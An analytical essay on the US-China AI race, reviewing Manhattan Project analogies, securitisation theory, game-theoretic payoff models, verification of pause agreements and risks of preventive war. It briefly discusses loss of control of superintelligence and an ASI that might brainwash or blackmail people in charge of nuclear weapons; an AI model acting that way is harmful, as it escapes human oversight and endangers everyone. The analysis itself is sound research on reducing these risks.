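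The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of US output in their most expensive year. Chessen and Martell put this at $100 billion today, though 0.4% of the current output of roughly $31 trillion would be nearer $125 billion. According to Fortune, Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had made about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Those commitments cover more than one year, so it is fairer to compare them with the whole cost of the Manhattan Project, which was a little under 1% of one year's output, or about $275 billion in today's economy. Anthropic alone has committed about three times that much, though much of the computing power will presumably serve customers rather than train new models.

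The state had to supply the money in 1941, but it no longer has to. A national project would mainly add government control, secrecy and the power to stop competitors, and its supporters have to justify those additions.

Private money also makes AI harder to stop. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) relays a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. But the physicists found it hard to stop even without shareholders, and public funding does not solve the problem. Tooze's Financial Times column cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent $5.5 trillion, in 1990s dollars, on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996. Much of it went to private contractors, who tried to keep Washington alarmed so that the money would continue.

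In 1942 nobody outside a few laboratories knew how to make an atomic bomb. The AI race relies on known mathematics and known types of model, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, and companies compete on data, refinements and access to chips. AI developers therefore have less to hide, and rivals start much closer together. The weights of a finished model are an exception, because a thief who copied them would have the whole product, while a spy with drawings of a bomb would still have had to build it.

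Only the president can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons compares this with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who can each decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. The harm would come later, from people misusing the model, so there is no single moment of use like a launch. She thinks the analogy helps here because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with that power.

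Gibbons's comparison is an argument against leaving AI to the companies, but also against a merged national project, because the president already has sole authority over nuclear weapons. The scientists of 1945 also found that their views on using the bomb counted for very little once the army had it.

The history is still useful despite these differences. Hatz argues that they sometimes make the comparison more useful, because we learn something by finding out that a successful nuclear policy is unlikely to work for AI. But they also make the Manhattan Project's success in 1945 a poor argument for a similar AI project.

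### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

The history leaves a further question, which is how a mistaken belief about a rival came to move so much money. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of this in 1998. They called the process securitisation, and it has four steps:

1. Someone with authority says that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, usually their country.
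2. The speaker proposes emergency measures that people would not normally accept.
3. The audience that matters, such as a legislature or the public, agrees.
4. The measures go ahead, and ordinary objections about cost or rights lose much of their force.

According to the theory, a threat can be real, but its size doesn't settle how people treat it. *Against Aschenbrenner*, by Gideon Futerman, gives the example of a power station near a border whose smoke kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the power station, but if a missile fired from the same place killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option.

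In the USCC's recommendation, the commission was the speaker and Congress was the audience. The commission presented China as a threat to the United States and proposed a Manhattan-style programme as the emergency measure. Congress has not created the programme, so the commission has completed only the first two steps.

AGI may be easy to securitise. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that direct experience of a technology competes with abstract stories about threats. Someone who uses a chatbot to write letters has a concrete idea of it and may not see it as a weapon. Nobody has experienced superintelligence, and once a government classifies the work, fewer people can compare the stories about threats with the technology itself.

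### Sears on why humanity loses

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, applied the theory to dangers that threaten everyone. He finished his dissertation shortly before he died in March 2023, and the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* includes its abstract. He asked why states so often fail to take extraordinary action to protect humankind. He compared describing a danger as a threat to humanity, which requires the great powers to restrain themselves together, with describing it as a threat to the nation from a rival, which requires the nation to stay ahead.

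Sears studied attempts to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the making of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He found that efforts on behalf of humanity fail when the great powers come to describe the danger in national terms rather than as a threat to all humanity, and so fear one another more than the danger they share. Three things influence which description wins: the stability of the balance of power, the strength of the domestic groups on each side, and the beliefs of political leaders.

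In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to a later study that Hatz cites, Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a 2026 journal article that builds on Sears, adds that Truman only half believed the bomb called for such measures and that Stalin seems never to have considered them. By the time most people recognised the danger, armies and alliances already depended on the weapon.

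Sears's finding is suggestive, but with only three cases it is hard to tell cause from symptom. Great powers that already distrust each other will probably both talk about national survival and refuse to cooperate, so the talk itself may do little harm. Sears partly concedes this by including the balance of power among his conditions. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* offers another explanation, that the system of separate states inclines policymakers to treat nuclear weapons and climate change as things humanity can live with for ever.

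The two descriptions can also both be true. Hatz reports the view that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both saw it as in their interest to keep the bomb from everyone else. Each government was protecting its own country, and the result was probably also good for humanity.

### Futerman's case against Aschenbrenner

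Futerman uses Sears's work to argue that *Situational Awareness* is dangerous as well as mistaken. Aschenbrenner says he is mainly describing what will happen. Futerman replies that telling powerful people their country's survival depends on superintelligence helps to bring about the race Aschenbrenner describes.

He counted words to show what the essay emphasises. It mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger that AGI poses to humanity, while three refer to an "existential race" with China. The counts are some evidence of the essay's tone, but they are a crude measure. Aschenbrenner devotes a chapter to controlling systems smarter than people, and a writer can explain that danger at length without using the word "humanity".

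Futerman makes a better argument against the plan to build a lead and use it for safety. The government will merge the laboratories only if someone convinces it that national survival depends on winning, and officials who believe that will not easily agree to slow down later. The missile gap and the last year of the Manhattan Project both support his argument, since neither programme stopped when the reason for hurrying disappeared.

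Another of his arguments has held up less well. He suggested that AGI might cost so much that only a frightened government would pay for it, and that states would then lose fairly little by pausing, because they had never wanted to spend the money. Private companies have since found the money without a national project.

### Whether talk can cause a race

Joseph Miller was one of several readers who replied to Futerman on the Effective Altruism Forum. He defended Aschenbrenner's right to make such predictions, writing that they are claims about the world and that there is nothing wrong with stating them if they are true. A true forecast can still have effects. If a respected banker says that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their savings and make it fail. But if the bank was already insolvent, the banker gave them a useful warning. To blame Aschenbrenner for a race, Futerman would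 have to show that it would have been milder, or would not have happened, without people like him.

Stephen Clare, another reader, thought Futerman had presented a choice between stories and left out what governments stand to gain. Aschenbrenner had claimed that a treaty would be unstable and that a Western lead is more likely to preserve political freedom. Clare accepted that both claims could be wrong, but thought a critic had to show that with evidence. Futerman conceded that he had missed the paragraph on treaties, though he still thought Aschenbrenner had dismissed them far too quickly. Clare agreed, but wanted an argument that securitisation is more dangerous overall than attempting cooperation that might collapse.

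Rivals may also act regardless of rhetoric. Charlie Harrison suggested that military and economic incentives could matter as much as rhetoric, or more. American officials kept quiet about their atomic bomb, for example, but Stalin responded to what spies told him and to the destruction of Hiroshima. Rhetoric did matter inside the United States, where Einstein's letter and the Gaither Report each helped start a build-up. The history therefore gives more reason to worry about how race talk affects the speaker's own government than how it affects the rival's.

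Milder language than "arms race" may also prompt a country to develop weapons. One of Belfield's readers mentioned that Japan supposedly began its biological weapons programme after Western writers warned about germ warfare and called for a ban, because the Japanese assumed the West must have such weapons.

Four kinds of evidence would help to show that talk had caused a race over AI:

- **Records of decisions.** A Chinese planning document might justify a new programme by citing American speeches or essays, much as Flyorov cited the silence of American journals.
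- **Timing.** Chinese spending on ASI might jump after a burst of American rhetoric, at a time when American chips, models and export rules had not changed.
- **A gap between belief and fact.** The bomber gap is the clearest historical case, because the United States was responding to hundreds of bombers that did not exist.
- **What happens after a correction.** If a government slowed down on learning that its rival was not racing, the belief had probably been driving it. The United States did not slow down in 1961, which suggests that by then other interests were keeping the missile programme going.

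There is already some evidence that talk of a race has had effects within the United States. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same appeal to national security in large AI companies' advice to the government on its 2025 AI plan. The companies had commercial reasons to oppose regulation anyway, so talk of a race may only have given them an argument against it.

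There is less evidence on China. China has reacted most clearly to export controls, and it would probably have done so even if no American had mentioned a race.

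## Whether self-interest forces states to race

Two governments could ignore all the talk of a race and still end up in one. Each might understand that hurrying towards ASI is dangerous and want both to stop, but carry on because it would be worse off if it stopped alone. People who defend racing often call this a "prisoner's dilemma". If they are right, even good evidence that China isn't racing would give the United States no reason to slow down.

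### How a payoff table works

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses nuclear weapons as an example. Each country has a payoff, a number for how much it likes the outcome. Suppose that building the weapons lowers a country's payoff by 1 point, and that a country with them can take 2 points from one without them. If both build, neither can take anything, and each ends up 1 point worse off than if neither had built.

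| | B doesn't build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't build** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

A's payoff comes first in each cell. If B doesn't build, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by holding back. A does better by building in either case, and so does B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both build and get −1 each, though both would prefer the 0 they would get if neither built.

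Game theorists call an outcome stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual building is the only stable outcome here. Mutual restraint isn't stable, because either country can gain a point by building instead.

Using the weapons is a different game, called a trust dilemma or stag hunt. Suppose that each country could retaliate after an attack, but that striking first would destroy some of the other's missiles. In the essay's example, both countries get 0 if they keep the peace. A country that attacks a peaceful rival gets −2 because the rival retaliates, and the rival gets −5. If both attack, each gets −4. A country that expects peace does best by keeping the peace, but one that expects an attack does slightly better by attacking too. Peace and war are therefore both stable, though both countries prefer peace.

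In both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma, two rival governments would rather both hold back than both race. If one government knew for certain that its rival was holding back, it would still race in a prisoner's dilemma but would hold back too in a trust dilemma.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would give up when they are already racing. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

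Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. How much a team values a rival's success depends on a parameter called enmity. At maximum enmity, a rival's success is worth 0, the same as a disaster. Each team then has to weigh a better chance of winning against a lower chance that its victory will go well.

Their formulas give these disaster risks at maximum enmity, when capability can be as high as 2:

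| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. Lower enmity reduces the danger. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, halving the enmity cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest encouraging teams to merge. That is an argument for a national project, though merging American companies would still leave China as a competitor.

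Surprisingly, the risk can be higher when teams know each other's capabilities. At maximum enmity, a team with a capability lead of 0.3 will choose a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% risk of disaster. If it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake it. Teams that don't know their relative positions can't react to a close rival in this way.

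Later work makes this result look fragile. According to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, teams that learn about their rivals may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut corners if they find they are close. *Information in risky technology races*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says public knowledge of capabilities seems helpful, at least in the early stages. It also advises readers not to rely too heavily on any one model, "including our own!"

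A bigger limitation for this question is that the teams in the model can't agree not to build the AI. One team always wins, and a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its worst enemy. The model therefore shows how a race could become reckless, but not whether two states would choose to race.

### The game in "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that self-interested states could choose not to race. They accept the assumptions of racing's supporters that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about their own survival. But they argue that a race would bring such risks of war, loss of control and concentrated power that states would face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other did.

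The payoff table they print doesn't quite match this description. In the cell where the row player cooperates and the column player defects, it has "2, 0". The row player's payoff normally comes first, so the country that held back would get 2 and the lone racer 0. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the other country did, and there would be no dilemma. The numbers fit the text only if the column player's payoff comes first. In the usual order, with the United States first, the table is:

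| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whether the United States does better by holding back depends on how likely China is to hold back too. Call that probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when 10*p* is more than 1 + *p*, so *p* must be above 1/9, or about 11%. On these numbers, the United States should hold back even if it thinks China will probably race.

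That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If a lone racer got 6, the United States would need to be 20% sure that China would hold back before doing the same. At 9 it would need to be 50% sure, and at 9.9 about 91%. If the payoff is above 10, racing is better even against a rival that is certain to hold back, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. So someone who thinks that a lone American project would probably succeed and would secure the country's future can reject the trust dilemma without making a logical error.

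The payoff of 0 for holding back alone matters just as much. It is only one point below the payoff for a mutual race, which is odd in a paper that assumes states dread being at a rival's mercy. If it were −50, the game would still be a trust dilemma, but the United States would need to be about 86% sure that China would hold back before doing so itself.

Another example in the paper also requires much more trust than 11%. Suppose the United States could build ASI now, with what it believes is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, and it regards Chinese domination and Chinese loss of control as equally fatal. A state that cares only about its own survival will build, because 10% is less than 20%, even though this endangers everyone else too. To prefer holding back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China won't build ASI.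 Inspections that cut the chance of China building it from 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, and so would a convincing argument that the United States has a 25% chance of losing control.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) revise the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing seem to have in mind. In that dilemma, a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. The revised version lowers the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because a race makes catastrophes more likely. It also lowers the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the leader may never get a decisive advantage if rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centres.

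Racing and holding back now both score 3 against a rival that holds back, so Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing still scores 1 against a rival that races, while holding back scores 0, so a government with even slight doubts that its rival will hold back should still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have made a stronger case against racing. A lone racer can lose control of its AI too, and that risk should push its payoff below 3, which would make holding back the better response to a rival that holds back. They mention that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory but leave this out of the numbers, which they say readers should treat only as a ranking.

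They also argue that a country's choice affects what its rival does. If American restraint makes Chinese restraint more likely, the United States shouldn't treat *p* as fixed. How strongly China responds is the same quantity as Richardson's *k*, and the evidence on it is thin.

### How bad losing control has to be

All these payoffs are assumptions. It is more useful to ask which assumptions lead to which game, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, do. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses is slower and more careful but may still get ASI first. A safe victory is worth 1. Four variables determine the rest:

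- The capability gap is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the winner takes everything, and a state that loses safely gets 0.
- The cost of losing control falls on both states, and it can be larger than the value of winning.
- Technological uncertainty determines how reliably a lead, or a burst of speed, turns into victory.

If a state that raced wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If a state that paused wins, there is none. The model has four possible results, which Roussel and his co-authors call worlds:

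| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race, and no other outcome is stable |
| Trust | Both pausing and both racing are stable, and both states prefer to pause |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, and neither gains by racing |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

In an example using the appendix's formulas, two equally capable states face a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe victory, worth 0.5. The benefit of racing depends on the risk a racer accepts divided by the uncertainty, here 0.15 ÷ 0.1 = 1.5. A state that races alone wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−1.5), or about 82%.

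Let *C* be the harm a state suffers from losing control. Racing alone is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), because 85% of the racer's victories are safe and the other 15% end in a loss of control. This equals 0.5 when *C* is about 1.59. Below that value both states race, and above it they are in a trust dilemma. If *C* exceeds about 8.86, a state should pause even if its rival races, since the pausing state still has an 18% chance of finishing first and averting the danger.

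The trust the states need falls quickly between those limits. When *C* is 2, each has to be about 79% sure the other will pause, but when *C* is 5, about 20% is enough. Less is at stake if the winner doesn't take everything, so an advantage of 0.7 lowers the first limit from 1.59 to about 0.81. Doubling the uncertainty lowers it to about 0.76, because a burst of speed is then less likely to decide the race.

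When one state has a large lead, the problem is instead that the leader may pause while the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader does best by pausing, but the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. Aschenbrenner hopes the United States will use part of its lead to work on safety. In this example it would, but China would use the time to catch up.

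The model favours a pause by assuming that ASI will be perfectly safe if the winner has paused. The 15% is also less reliable than it looks. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys that ask AI researchers how likely a catastrophe is, which don't measure how much of that risk comes from racing. If some of the danger remains after a pause, pausing reduces the risk by less, and losing control has to be worse before a pause makes sense.

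### Other models

In the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a similar result with a simpler model. Two countries each develop AGI either carefully or faster, with less attention to risk. The first to get AGI benefits more than the other. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which represents dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control.

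Suppose, with invented numbers, that being first is worth 100 points and being second 20. If both countries are careful, each has a 50% chance of being first. If one accelerates alone, its chance rises to 80%, which is worth an extra 24 points (30% of the 80-point difference). If the shared harm from accelerating is 10 points, both countries will accelerate, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is 40, they are in a trust dilemma, and each should be careful as long as it is more than 60% sure the other will be (24 ÷ 40).

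The RAND model and Roussel's lead to different conclusions about how to respond to a rival that is certain to race. Abraham and colleagues, in the RAND model, assume that both countries suffer the full harm as soon as one accelerates, so the other may as well accelerate too, however terrible the harm. In Roussel's model, a careful country can still prevent a catastrophe by winning. The models therefore differ on whether one party's caution protects anyone when the other is reckless, which Grace also asked with her thin-ice analogy. Caution probably does protect people if the careful country is well ahead, but probably not if it is behind.

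Abraham and colleagues also let the game run in rounds until AGI arrives. Countries then care about what they earn in the meantime, so caution is easier to sustain if it earns more than acceleration during those rounds. In the invented example with a shared cost of 10, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 14 points. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, caution has to earn about 1.6 points more per round than acceleration to outweigh that gain. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 14 points more per round. Short timelines therefore make restraint harder. Restraint may be hard in any case, because faster development usually brings in more revenue.

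Some models still produce only a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines each country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Because this formula has no term for a disaster that hurts both, slowing down for safety can only make a country less secure. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a single-round game between the United States and China that ends in mutual sabotage. When he adds existential risks that build up over time, cooperation becomes possible.

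Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find much the same pattern for two companies that can change speed at any moment. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium but keeping to a safe pace is not. At medium risk both are equilibria, and at high risk only the safe pace is. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

### The number that would decide

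Almost every model in which restraint can win makes a comparison between the shared danger of racing and the private gain from getting there first. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces it to one line. Suppose that a government knows its rival has stopped. It should build ASI only if the chance of catastrophe is below

value of winning ÷ (value of winning + harm of catastrophe)

If a catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good, the limit on the risk of catastrophe is 50%. If it would be nine times as bad, the limit is 10%, and if 99 times as bad, 1%. The game is a trust dilemma when the risk is above the limit and a prisoner's dilemma when it is below.

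The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose to China, because a rival that has stopped can't win. But the worse losing would be, the more a government needs to trust its rival before it stops. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 15% and that a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, each side must be about 63% sure that the other will stop. If losing is five times as bad, each must be about 84% sure. The essay is right that fear of losing can't turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can still make an agreement much harder to reach.

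The dispute therefore depends on the highest risk of catastrophe that the American and Chinese governments would each accept to build ASI if certain that the other had stopped. Katzke and Futerman are right about the game if their leaders expect a higher risk than that, and the supporters of racing are right if those leaders expect a lower one. Researchers could estimate both numbers by interviewing officials or by running war games in which players know the rival has shut down its project.

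So far there are only hints of how governments see the risk of an AI takeover, and most come from people who run companies and don't decide whether a country signs a treaty. According to the LessWrong essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put that risk at 10% or more, while Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero".

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed; the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that November; and a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity. But this evidence is mostly about whether people think a catastrophe could happen, while their model fixes the probability of a catastrophe at 15% and varies only how bad it would be. Much of the evidence is also from 2023. The evidence from autumn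 2026 is mixed. Trump said that whoever wins the AI race "wins", while *Qiushi* warned of a threat to humanity's survival.

Perceptions matter more than the true risk. A president who wrongly thinks ASI is safe will act as if in a prisoner's dilemma, even if experts can show the real game is a trust dilemma. Presidents may also accept more danger than these models suggest. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

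Better evidence of danger may not be enough to make governments stop racing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster but put players at personal risk. How often players chose the unsafe option did not differ significantly between games with a maximum risk of 60% and 90%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Their position in the race and their opponents' moves mattered more. A laboratory game is only limited evidence of how governments would behave.

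Leaders' interests may also differ from their citizens'. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American governing party faces a presidential election every four years, so it may prefer a quick success to a safer country in ten years. One reader of the LessWrong essay suggested that a leader who expects ASI to cure ageing might accept a risk that most voters would not, for the chance to live for a very long time. The essay's author doubted that government leaders think this way yet, but thought that heads of AI companies might.

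### Checking that the other side has stopped

A trust dilemma helps only if each government can find out what the other is doing. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that this is possible, because they expect an ASI project to need enormous data centres that other countries could easily observe. They also propose using whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips. Because they think restraint is so much better for both sides, they argue that these checks could be "far from perfect". Their 11% threshold supports this argument, though the 90% figure in their example does not.

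Katzke and Futerman also discuss why arms control is so rare. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that make a country easier to attack. Later work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe suggests that agreements work best when inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology isn't part of everything a country does. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a project to build ASI would meet both.

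This assumes that ASI would come from a separate project. If companies reach it by steadily improving their existing products, inspectors will see the same chips, buildings and engineers at a legal project as at an illegal one. A government could also try to hide a data centre inside a steelworks that already draws a lot of power.

Better algorithms would make it easier to hide a violation of an agreement, because the violation would need fewer chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that, as the necessary computing power shrinks, the detection of hidden capacity would be the first part of an agreement to fail. Existing methods can find a large data centre, but it is unclear whether they would find a single rack.

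An agreement might therefore have to restrict research as well as chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible ways to check such limits, including search warrants, whistleblowers and reviews of training code, but says some are not ready to use. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), acknowledges that the technology for remote checks is immature. Until it improves, inspectors would probably have to stay on site continuously, or owners would have to switch off their chips.

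Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. The older *Racing to the Precipice* finds that ignorance is safer, but the teams in its model have no agreement to protect, so they can only learn how close their rivals are. Once there is an agreement, each side needs to see what the other is doing in order to keep it.

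Good monitoring could make an agreement hold even in a prisoner's dilemma. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for a mutual pause, 1 for a mutual race and 3.2 for cheating successfully. If the other country detects the cheating in time, it starts racing again and the cheater gets only 1. A 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than pausing, since its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5.

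But monitors have to detect cheating before the cheat catches up, and the time they have shrinks as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding computing power, so a secret project that would need 12 months to catch up at the start would need only 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Monitoring therefore has to become more intensive, and in Gan's main example it costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause.

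Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides the most important of them, so the dates are not forecasts. In his model, the amount of monitoring needed depends heavily on what a government wants from verification. With a 32% chance of detection, a country gains nothing on average by cheating, but if it cheats anyway it still succeeds about two times in three. A government that regards a rival's ASI as the end of its independence would probably want cheating to succeed much less often. On Gan's numbers, cutting the chance of success to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, and would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

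## What racing risks: war and loss of control

The payoff models assign numbers to war and loss of control but don't show how a race would cause either. Katzke and Futerman offer an explanation, accepting for the sake of argument that ASI would bring a decisive military advantage. Every nuclear-armed rival would then have an urgent reason to stop the project before it succeeded. And if the project lost control of such a system, its own government would face something that could defeat any army.

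Supporters of racing can avoid this argument by denying that the winner could dominate others, but they would then lose most of their reason to hurry, because coming second would matter much less.

### What a decisive military advantage requires

A decisive military advantage is a lead so large that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could resist or deter whoever holds it. Katzke and Futerman think ASI would give its first owner such a lead only if it increased military power in a sudden leap and that power could defeat nuclear deterrence.

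If progress were gradual, rivals could build their own systems in time to roughly keep up, or see the threat coming and interfere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point with hypothetical numbered levels of AI capability. A state at level 30 might dominate a state at level 15 but have only a small edge over one at level 29. To dominate its rivals, the leader would therefore have to gain a wide lead and keep it, not just reach a particular level first.

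*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of military dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might be able to wreck a rival's power grid with a cyberweapon or overwhelm its army with drones, but the rival could still destroy the dominant state's cities. A "strategic monopoly" would remove that threat too, leaving every rival at the winner's mercy. Only a monopoly meets the second condition. The Trump administration's goal of "global AI dominance", which Rendall and colleagues quote, could mean either kind, and a nervous rival might assume it means a monopoly.

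### Whether ASI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Stanford political scientist James Fearon doubts that any AI could give a state a strategic monopoly. He gives his reasons in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons changed world politics because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its bombs make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to wrestling, where size and strength count. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome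 may win even if its army is weaker. A country that grew enormously rich from AI would still face that risk in a crisis with another nuclear power.

To escape nuclear deterrence, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide the means for both. Fearon replies that the defender would have countermeasures. It could build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and decide some of its moves by tossing a coin in private, which even a superintelligence could not predict. If new sensors made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A state facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country, as traffickers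 smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences.

But these countermeasures take time, and a leap in capability within months might leave a slow defender exposed. Fearon admits he has no answer to an ASI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons, though he doubts nuclear war would then be among the five biggest problems. He dislikes arguments that credit ASI with any power the laws of physics allow, because no policy could protect anyone from such an ASI.

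Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. People who speculate about whether ASI could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to be certain that Fearon is right, but it doesn't show that ASI would win. On present evidence, the second condition is a guess about machines that don't exist, and a government that races for a decisive advantage is relying on that guess.

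### Why a rival might attack first

Even if Fearon is right, a government that disagrees with him might still start a war. Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst, argues in the same collection that stability depends less on what AI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. He worries mainly about preventive attacks, in which a state tries to weaken an adversary before an expected threat arrives. The targets could include data centres, chip factories, power lines or researchers, and the methods range from missiles to covert sabotage.

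Katzke and Futerman describe how a race could lead to such an attack. American supporters of racing have given China reason to worry. Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which he hoped might lead to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Chinese leaders who took this seriously would have to act before the United States built such AI, because afterwards they could no longer deter anyone. An all-out nuclear strike would be suicidal, but they might hope that hacking a few data centres, or firing conventional missiles at them, would not lead to nuclear war.

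The decision to attack would depend heavily on how likely the attack was to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders see a 30% chance that an American project will put them at America's mercy, which they consider as bad as a nuclear war. If an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project, attacking makes sense to them as long as they put the risk of it causing a nuclear war below about 18%. If the attack has only a 10% chance of success, that limit falls to about 4%. Spare data centres can therefore help to keep the peace by making an attack less likely to succeed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend this kind of resilience as part of a strategy that aims to avoid disaster during the race rather than to win or slow it.

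China could keep up without attacking by stealing from the American project, but the United States would then lose the lead that was supposed to give it time for safety work. Security strict enough to prevent theft would leave China with fewer alternatives to force. Katzke and Futerman add that it would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, where one attack could destroy more of it. The choice is a little less stark than they suggest, because spying can also reassure governments. In 1961, American intelligence found that the missile gap did not exist. A project that protected its model weights but let rivals see roughly how far it had got might avoid both problems.

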